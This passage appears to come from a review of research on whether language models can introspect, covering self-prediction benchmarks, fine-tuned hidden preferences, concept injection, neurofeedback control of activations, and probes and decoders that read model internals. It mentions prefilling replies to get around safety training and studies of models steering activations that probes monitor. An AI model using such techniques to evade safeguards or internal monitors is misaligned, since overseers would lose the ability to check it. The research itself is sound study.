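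It would be more useful to predict whether a model will abandon its answer when a user asks, "Are you sure?" On this kind of question, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy. GPT-4o had seen enough examples to predict Llama's behaviour about as well, with 76.5% accuracy.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model might predict its own answers better than an unrelated model could, even without access to how it produces them, because the answers it rates as likely resemble the ones it gives. Similarly, a man who assumes that everyone shares his taste in films will predict his own choices well, his twin's nearly as well, and a stranger's badly. A nearly identical model is therefore a better comparison than an unrelated one.

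Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested the grammar judgements of 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. They used some models that were almost identical, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers can directly compare the probabilities it assigns to "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They can also ask the model which sentence is better English. If its answer draws on its own probabilities, the answer should match them better than it matches those of a nearly identical model.

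Song and colleagues started with 1,048 pairs of sentences and analysed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest. The models usually answered the questions correctly and usually gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. But a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above .25. Its answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, the answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models.

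They got the same result when they asked which of two words would better continue a text, whether the text was a Wikipedia article, a news story, a nonsensical sentence or a random sequence of words.

These questions may have been a poor way to look for introspection. Whether a sentence is good English depends on English, not on the habits of the person answering. A model that ignored its own probabilities and relied on what it had read about grammar would be answering the question as posed. The experiment does show that linguists can't safely treat such answers as a description of how a model produces sentences, which was one of the researchers' main concerns. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could describe its probabilities if asked.

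The results conflict with those in *Looking Inward* less than the two titles suggest. Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before special training, which Song and colleagues did not use. The main disagreement is over why the trained models had an advantage. Song and colleagues pointed out that Binder's team had not controlled for how similar the models were.

Binder's experiment with changed behaviour partly answers this objection, because it compares a model with its own earlier version, which is very similar to it. The changed model's predictions still fitted the new version better. A fuller test would train a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's answers, then check whether Llama still predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted Llama's.

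### Introspect-Bench

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without training them to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items across four tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the ten models whose results they list.

| What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of its reply, such as the third | 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) | 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
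| Predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step | 54.1% (Hermes 4 405B) | 70.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Recognise which version of a question led to its reply | 36.3% (Hermes 4 405B) | 60.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91.0% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 99.2% (GPT-4o) |

All the models wrote clues so well that their scores on this task barely differed. The scores for recognising a question are hard to interpret because the paper describes a choice among five versions in one place and three in another. If there were three, guessing would score 33%, and several models scored only slightly higher.

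Overall, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour. But their observers, unlike Binder's, had not been trained on the model they were predicting, which made their task harder. The researchers also describe no control for similarity, so a model that assumed every other model writes as it does could have produced the same result.

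This is the sharpest conflict among the studies, since Song and colleagues also tested models without special training and found no sign of privileged access. Both conclusions could be true, because the two teams used different tasks and mostly different models, and Song and colleagues allowed that larger commercial models might do better. But we would also expect the advantage on Introspect-Bench if the models had no privileged access, so it is weak evidence against Song and colleagues' conclusion.

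For the ethical dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked for an immediate answer in two ways. They asked the model either what to do or to predict what it would decide after careful reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate choices were.

To find out why, the researchers looked inside a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The prompt for a prediction and the prompt for an immediate choice began to lead to different answers at layer 60. The model also spread its attention more widely over the text when predicting its later decision, which the researchers call attention diffusion. Substituting the attention pattern from the prediction run into the immediate-choice run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two.

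They conjectured that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have made a better prediction by analyzing the dilemma more thoroughly, without using any information about itself. An observer who read the dilemma more carefully might improve in the same way.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with particular words. The model became better at predicting its first word when asked, although its training had contained no such questions. But they had restricted its output to the 50 words used in training, so it could have answered correctly just by starting its reply as usual, which would be a case of causal bypassing.

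### Hidden preferences

A model can predict its next word without knowing anything about why it would choose that word. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how much weight they gave to each feature of the options before them, which comes closer to giving a reason for a choice. Jan Betley and colleagues had already found that models fine-tuned to take risks could describe themselves as risk-seeking, and Plunkett's team wanted to know whether models could report their preferences in more detail.

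They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom always chose between two things of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat, and Thor for a refrigerator. Each character had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and 100, for features such as floor area and ceiling height. The better option had the higher weighted total. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and no one could guess which from common sense.

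The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to calculate the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each feature.

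Each report's score is the correlation between the reported weights and the weights revealed by the choices. In a simplified example with three features, if Macbeth's choices reveal weights of 3 for floor area, −1 for noise and 2 for natural light, and the model reports 2, 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.96.

1. Subtract the average from each number. The revealed weights average 4/3, which leaves 5/3, −7/3 and 2/3. The reported weights average 1, which leaves 1, −1 and 0.
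2. Multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 5/3 + 7/3 + 0 = 4.
3. For each set from step 1, square the numbers, add them and take the square root. This gives about 2.94 and 1.41.
4. Divide 4 by the product of 2.94 and 1.41. The correlation is about 0.96.

If the model had reported 0, 2 and 1, the correlation would be −0.96, because the report would have reversed the importance of floor area and noise. A report of 7, 5 and 6 would also score 0.96, even though it wrongly implies that Macbeth likes noise. For a single character, a high correlation shows that the model knows how its preferences compare with each other, but not that each number is right.

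Across all the characters, the correlation was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned the new preferences, had correlations of .10 and −.01 on the same questions. The fine-tuned models were therefore not just guessing what most people would prefer.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the experimenters had not instilled, such as which cereal the models thought Jean Valjean would buy. For these preferences, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could have used common sense for both these choices and the reports, so these figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the ones for random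 preferences.

People can do about as well. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for human reports of this kind is about .80, from a 2025 study by Adam Morris and colleagues. Participants in that study were much more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's readers were about most of their judgements of the job applicant, though other studies have found people less accurate.

The experiment did not include an observer, but one who saw the models' choices would probably have estimated the weights more accurately than the models did, since the researchers calculated the true weights from those choices. An observer who saw only the conversation in which a model gave its report would have had no evidence to base an estimate on, so the models did have an advantage over that observer.

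These findings are compatible with Song's results. Plunkett's team asked about preferences that differed from common sense, whereas a question about grammar has an answer most models already know. Plunkett's team also left open whether the models were introspecting, since causal bypassing could explain the accurate reports too.

### Learning to choose before learning to report

Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, later investigated whether accurate reports come from the same source as the choices. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model whose activations and weights they could examine. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. They trained it on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports. They then compared two copies of the adapter saved at different points in training.

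| Saved copy | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model could choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa quite well but reported poorly on how it was choosing. By the later checkpoint, its choices were slightly better and its reports were accurate, although training had not rewarded accurate reports.

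Smaller models from the same family, down to 0.6 billion weights, learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report these preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the reports became negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers could not fully explain. Consistent with Plunkett's results, training on choices can produce accurate reports, but only in some models and at some stages of training.

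The delay between choosing well and reporting well does not always occur either. In Google's Gemma-4 31B, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor. In Qwen3-32B, the delay mostly disappeared when the model could write out its reasoning before answering. The model may have used this reasoning to work out how it would choose, but the researchers did not test this.

### Moving preferences to earlier layers

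Atkinson and colleagues thought the reports might have improved because the preferences now appeared earlier in the network, leaving more layers to turn them into reports.

They tested this by removing the adapter from more and more layers and checking when the model's choices and reports changed. The later copy changed five or six layers sooner than the earlier copy, which suggests that its preferences were stored in earlier layers. They found a similar difference between accurate and inaccurate versions of Gemma-4 31B.

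That doesn't show that the move caused the improvement. For stronger evidence, they controlled where the preferences could be stored. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and when they trained an adapter on all of them, the model failed to report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate and its choices remained good. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come from training fewer weights.

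### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

If a report is grounded in a preference, the parts of the network that produce the choice should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, which gave them a separate list of scores for each task.

They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no nonzero entries in the same position. For example, (3, 0, 1) has a similarity of 1 with (6, 0, 2) and 0 with (0, 5, 0).

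For each of 32 new characters, they trained two small adapters on the same choices, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on top of the late one. They kept only pairs in which both versions chose well but one reported accurately (a correlation above 0.9) and the other did not (below 0.3). The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

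The layers showed the same pattern. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also kept the adapter parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

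This is better evidence of grounding than an accurate report alone, which a model could give from a memorised description of itself. Researchers can run the test without understanding the report, which could make it useful for claims that are hard to check.

The test does not yet work for individual models, though. Similarity varied so much among the models that reported accurately that a low score is weak evidence about any one model. All the accurate models were also built on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints might explain part of the gap.

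Atkinson and colleagues looked for the same relationship within a single checkpoint. Across the 100 characters at the early checkpoint, similarity was only slightly higher where the reports were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.197 and a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. This relationship is too weak for a developer to use in deciding whether to believe a model's report about a particular preference.

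## Can a model detect its own internal states?

A preference that fine-tuning has stored in a model's weights persists across conversations, but an activation pattern may last for only a few tokens. To check a model's report of such a pattern, a researcher has to know what the pattern was at that moment. One way to know is to insert the pattern deliberately, as Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did with concept injection.

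### Planting a thought

The main experiment, first published in October 2025, worked like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average from the pattern for bread. The remainder should represent bread in particular, not the general business of answering a request.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
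4. Multiply the bread pattern by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
5. Ask the same question without injecting anything, to count false alarms.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers for each token. If the bread request produces (2, 5, 1) and the average for other words is (1, 1, 2), the difference is (1, 4, −1). At a strength of 2, the researcher doubles the difference and adds the result, (2, 8, −2), to a token's numbers, which changes (3, 0, 4) to (5, 8, 2).

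Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because the injection continues while the model writes, so the model could mention the concept and then identify it by reading its own text. In one failed trial, the model first denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

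Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.)

Even the best models failed about four times in five. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything, but the injected concept still appeared in its reply, as when it said that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over the whole reply. After an injection of "dust", one model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see it.

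Successful replies often included details that nobody could check, such as a description of how the thought felt. Lindsey warned that the model may have invented these details. His experiment tests only whether the model correctly reports detecting something and correctly names the concept.

### Does an injection just make the model say yes?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Victor Godet got a different result with Mistral-22B. An injection pushed that model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injections. But Godet also found that the model could detect injections better than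 chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. A bias towards "yes" may therefore explain some results, but probably not all of them.

Injecting a pattern for "bread" into a model's activations makes it more likely to write "bread" even if it can't detect the pattern. Naming the concept is therefore less impressive than detecting that something in the activations does not fit the conversation.

A model can apparently notice an injected thought without being able to identify it. When Lindsey subtracted concept patterns instead of adding them, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about as often, but the words it named, such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", followed no discernible pattern. These answers are hard to judge right or wrong because nobody knows what the negative of a concept should represent in a model.

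Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored whether models detected an injected concept separately from whether they could name it, in more than 61,000 trials on a Qwen model and 26,000 on a Llama model. According to Singh and colleagues, the models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify the concept, and often guessed a common word. Lederman and Mahowald also tested a simpler explanation for the detections, that the injection lowers the probability the model assigns to the prompt's ordinary text and the model reacts to that. According to Macar and colleagues, this explained some of the behaviour but not all of it.

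### Thoughts, text and other people's words

People can usually tell thinking of bread from reading the word "bread". To test whether models can do something similar, Lindsey showed them a sentence while injecting an unrelated concept over its tokens. In one run he asked the model which word it thought of as it read the sentence, and in another to copy the sentence out. A judge matched the model's word to the closest of ten concepts, including the injected one, so guessing would have succeeded 10% of the time. Every model he tested did well above chance on the two tasks together. He did not find this very surprising, because the later layers of a language model are known to hold abstract information alongside the words it has read.

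Another experiment used a common trick in which users write part of a model's reply for it, sometimes to get around its safety training. Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, then wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

A model could conclude that it hadn't meant to say "bread" just by rereading the conversation and judging the word an unlikely answer. But when Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into Opus 4.1's activations for the original sentence, which came before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the reply, which recorded something like what it had been about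 to say.

After accepting the word, the model made up a reason for having thought of it. People in choice-blindness experiments do much the same when they explain a choice they never made. The comparison is loose, though, because Lindsey altered the model's record of its intention, while the card trick did not change people's memories.

He also tested whether models can control a representation when instructed to. He told them to write out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for the word "aquariums". In all the models, the match was closer when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so the model could represent the concept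 without it affecting the sentence.

This doesn't require the model to have any information about its activations. The instruction contains the word "aquariums", and attention may carry that word forward more strongly when the instruction marks it as important. A fairer test of control would hide the target from the model.

### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, a person might watch a circle that grows and shrinks with some measure of their brain activity. They try to make the circle bigger without knowing what the measure is.

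Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in 2025. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish sentences about acceptable behaviour from sentences about unacceptable behaviour. They then showed the model sentences labelled with the probe's classification of the model's activations, and asked it to label new ones. In other trials, the model had to produce a sentence that would receive a particular label. The models predicted the labels well above chance, and their activations shifted towards the target label. The researchers concluded that models can monitor and control their own activations.

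Singh and colleagues pointed out that a model could get the labels right without any such access. One sentence in the data is about telling a crying baby "I loved her", and another is about telling the baby "I hated her". A model can learn from the examples that kind acts get one label and cruel acts the other, then label the next sentence from its text alone.

In one of two tests, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still measured a real property of the model's activations, but that property no longer corresponded to kindness or any other recognisable concept. The models' accuracy dropped almost to what they would have scored by always guessing the more common label.

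The other test used labels that Ji-An's team had derived from the directions in which the activations varied most, without using moral categories. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifier predicted these labels at least as well as the models did, although it had no information about the later layers.

They found the same weakness in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models judged how strongly they held a fact that the prompt contradicted. For example, the prompt might say that a man worked in London when the model had learned that he worked in Paris. The reference labels came from the model's activations and fell into three classes. Llama 3-70B classified the strength of its original belief correctly 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two of the names, without the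 sentence containing the contradiction, scored about 50%. This shows that much of the answer was available in the input, although the two scores are not a fair comparison of ability because the classifier had hundreds of training examples and the model only 30.

The shuffled probe result is less conclusive, because a model with some access to its activations might still fail to identify an arbitrary direction among thousands from a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task might reveal privileged access, and claim only that the existing versions do not.

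Aoki and colleagues published a stricter test of control in September 2026. They objected that a model told to imitate the "acceptable" label can simply write about kindness. Ji-An's team had sometimes replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence, but the model might still have been planning to write something kind, and the probe could have detected that plan.

In the new test, the model had to output the same sentence 50 times. It received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn, and was told only to try to score as high as possible. In some sessions the score rose as the model's activations moved towards one label, such as positive sentiment. In others it rose as the activations moved the opposite way, and in others it was random. Someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured.

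A model that could steer its activations would have moved them in opposite directions under the two opposite scoring rules. In the results Aoki and colleagues plot for sentiment at the middle layer, the activations drifted towards the positive side under all three rules, including the random one. Across four Llama and Qwen models, three kinds of sentence and five layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. But the differences were small and depended heavily on the model and the kind of sentence. Sentences about sentiment produced 24 of the 45, while true and false statements produced 8.

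Forty-five significant results are too many to be due to chance, but they don't prove that the models were controlling anything. The scores are part of the model's input, and a long run of high scores could by itself make the model's activations more positive. If the sentences were already slightly positive at the start, the rule that rewarded positive sentiment would also have given higher scores. That could explain why sentiment showed the effect most often, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

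### Tampering or an odd prompt?

In concept injection, unlike in the original neurofeedback task, a model cannot infer the answer from the text alone, because the prompt is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. Singh and colleagues accept this but object that Lindsey's trials were all either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by noticing something unusual without registering that the disturbance was inside it.

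They therefore added trials with unaltered activations, in which the prompt began with about twenty sentences telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and must relate everything it said to it. If models specifically detect tampering with their activations, they should not report an injected thought in these trials.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and few false alarms, but when given an obsessive prompt and no injection, they often reported an injection anyway. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real one and in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt, but never in trials with neither.

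Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B answered under one of the two wordings they tried. A few answers were invalid.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing happened" | "You injected a thought" | "You manipulated the prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
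| Added the obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model was almost as likely to attribute the change to the prompt as to report the injection. It did no better with the other wording, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues concluded that the reports fit a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

The results in the table are not entirely bad for the model, though. It reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when there was only obsessive text in its prompt. It also overlooked that text more than half the time, even though it could have found it by reading the prompt, so it may be poor at the whole task, not only at the part that requires access to its activations.

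The injection layer may also have mattered. Singh and colleagues used whichever layer gave the most correct answers, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. Lindsey's best results came from injecting about two-thirds of the way through the model. Almost the whole network processes an injection at layer 2 as if it had come from the input, so it may be harder to distinguish from a change in the prompt than a later injection.

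A model that confuses the two kinds of trial could still have an internal monitor. Singh and colleagues note that a monitor might register what a state is about but not where it came from. Similarly, people sometimes remember a fact but not whether they read it or heard it.

### Detections that never reach the answer

A few months before this criticism appeared, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) had made the task harder in another way in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange that they had written in advance, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The model could not infer the answer from strange words of its own, because it had written none of the exchange. Since the injection had ended, the model had only the activations stored from that exchange to go on.

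Initially, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then expanded the prompt with the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could retrieve information about its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

They also estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In the later layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The model seemed to contain evidence of the injection that its final layers suppressed in the answer.

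The researchers also tested whether the model's answers carried information about which concept they had injected, by asking it to choose from a numbered list of nine. If the nine concepts were equally likely, perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information. The model's choices carried 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits with the most favourable prompt, although even with that prompt it never identified cats or bread.

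Three results limit what this shows. An injection did not affect responses to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Under several prompts, it shifted these responses more than the response to the question about injection. The document that helped this model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers falsely said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights, it reported fine-tuning about as well as it had reported injections. Its reports apparently matched whatever explanation the researchers gave for the disturbance, as Singh and colleagues would expect.

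Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replied to that criticism in a revised version of the paper. They do not claim that the model monitors its own states in the stronger, second-order sense, and leave open whether the hidden signal could distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. They also agree with Lederman and Mahowald that reading a concept out of the later layers shows that the injection still has effects, not that the model recognises it.

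Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disputed this result. Without an added document, they too found weak detection in this model, at 55% accuracy, but adding any of the documents they tried raised accuracy to between 79% and 94%. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing.

### How the model comes to say no

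Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials and gave no false alarms. They used an interpretability tool to break the model's activity into smaller patterns called features.

Macar and colleagues found a two-stage process. By default, features from about layer 45 onwards, which they call gates, push the model to answer "no". Just after the point of injection, a very large number of other features each respond to a different kind of disturbance and weaken the gates. If they weaken the gates enough, the model can answer "yes".

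To check this, the researchers left the injection in place but reset the top 200 gates to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model still named the concept nearly as often as before the reset. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore depend on largely different parts of this network.

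The mechanism is not a simple push towards "yes" in one direction, because adding a pattern and subtracting the same pattern can both cause a detection. For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the researchers injected the difference between the two patterns in each direction. Both directions caused a detection in 23% of pairs.

Training after the first phase seems to create this ability. The "base" version of Gemma, which had been through only that first phase, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Among the copies of the open model OLMo released from several stages of training, the first that could tell whether there was an injection was the one trained to prefer the better of two replies. The subject of the replies hardly mattered, since the ability still appeared when Macar and colleagues repeated this training with different kinds of material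 left out.

The same later training also teaches models to refuse some requests, which appears to hide part of the ability. At a lower injection strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named 24.1% of the concepts, up from 4.6%.

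Fine-tuning can improve detection much further. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections, and Macar and colleagues report that it detected as many as 95.5% of them and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues leave such models out of their argument because fine-tuning may create a new detector instead of revealing an existing one.

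### How much survives

The neurofeedback results are weakened the most. Someone with only the text could have done as well as the models on the original prediction tasks, and when Aoki and colleagues hid the target of control, only small and inconsistent effects remained.

The injection results are stronger evidence. In several models from different developers, changing the activations changes what the model reports, and false alarms are rare under suitable prompts. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the injection stopped before the model received the question. These reports are grounded in an internal disturbance that someone reading only the conversation could not detect, so the model has an advantage over that reader.

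It is much less clear that the models know what they are reporting. They confuse an injection with an obsessive prompt or with fine-tuning, and they may detect a concept without being able to name it. The mechanism in Gemma is more general than the simple threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, since it responds to many kinds of disturbance. But its gates mostly correspond to ordinary negative answers, and they could function without representing that someone has altered the model's activations. Evidence that the model also uses the same signal for other purposes would strengthen the case that it represents its own state.

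Lindsey also pointed out that injections are unlike anything in a model's training, so it is unclear why a model would have learned to detect them. It may have learned to detect text that doesn't fit its context, and injections may happen to trigger the same mechanism. That would explain why an odd prompt can trigger it too.

A model that detects an artificially added pattern for "bread" may still have no access to the ordinary states behind its answers, such as the two paths Claude used to add 36 and 59. The experiment with the filled-in replies comes closest to normal use, because users do sometimes write part of a model's reply. In that experiment, Opus 4.1 used a record of what it had been about to say, and an experimenter who altered the record could make it claim as its own a word it had never chosen.

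## Can interpretability tools supply the access a system lacks?

A model that reports its own activations unreliably might still learn about them from a tool, as a person with diabetes learns her blood sugar level from a meter. A probe tests activations for one property, tracing methods find which parts of a network led to an output, and a decoder describes activations in sentences. All of these tools can be wrong, and researchers use different methods to catch each one's errors.

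### Probes

A researcher can test whether a model encodes the language of a text by training a probe to distinguish its activations on Spanish texts from those on French texts. Suppose a layer has three numbers for each token. The probe multiplies them by 2, −1 and 0, adds the results, and outputs "Spanish" if the total is above zero and "French" otherwise. An activation of (3, 1, 4) gives 5, so the output is "Spanish", and (1, 4, 2) gives −2, so the output is "French".

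She can catch ordinary errors by trying the probe on new texts whose language she knows. But a probe can also correctly detect information that the model never uses. To check, she can shift the activations for a Spanish text in the probe's "French" direction and prompt the model to write "hello" in the language of the text. If it still writes "hola", the probe may have detected information about the language that the model doesn't use for its answer.

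### Tracing

The simplest tracing method is activation patching. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give an example with four steps:

1. Run a model on "Paris is the capital of", which it completes with "France".
2. Run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save its activations for "Rome" in one group of layers.
3. Run the first sentence again, but put the saved activations in place of those for "Paris".
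4. See whether the answer changes to "Italy".

If it does, the answer depended on information about the city in those layers. If it doesn't, the layers may still matter, because another part of the network could carry the same information.

Testing every part of a large network this way takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects of many features at once. They draw the results as a graph, with arrows from the features that contributed to an output. An arrow can be wrong because the estimate assumes that effects are proportional to the change in a feature. To check an arrow, researchers change the feature and compare the result with the prediction, as Anthropic's team did with Claude's table for adding digits.

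### Decoders

A decoder is a language model trained to put another model's activations into words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained one on activations paired with questions and answers, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended the training to more kinds of task. These decoders learn from cases where researchers already know the answer, which limits their training data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train decoders without known answers. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into text, and the second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. For example, if always guessing the average activation gives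 a squared error of 0.5, and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, the text accounts for 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variation. The paper's decoders reached 60% to 80%.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the decoder's text already mentioned rabbits repeatedly. To check whether the model was planning to end the line with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

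Some of a decoder's mistakes are easy to spot by comparing its description with the text the model was reading. For example, it may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

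Claims about what the model believes need evidence besides the decoder's output. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the decoder's output suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

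A decoder can also miss a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the part that a decoder can put into words. A decoder's answer doesn't come with a measure of confidence either. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence, using models that held a secret word they never wrote. The best method had the decoder score every candidate word, which works only if someone can list the candidates.

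A decoder may not always work better than asking the model. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles*, Qwen3-8B gave fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The decoder marked three details as doubtful, two of which were false. Asking the model follow-up questions about them worked about as well.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li and colleagues used interpretability tools to produce correct answers about a model, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to give those answers itself. They trained it on questions of three kinds:

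- What sort of input activates a particular feature? The answer might be "city names".
- Would replacing an activation change the output, and to what, as in the example of Paris and Rome?
- Would removing a hint, such as "Hint: B", change the answer to a multiple-choice question?

For the last two, the researchers could run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction. They checked descriptions of features in two ways. One language model rated how well a description matched an existing one, and another used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active. If the description "city names" is right, the feature's activity should rise at "Tokyo" and "Paris". The second method's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

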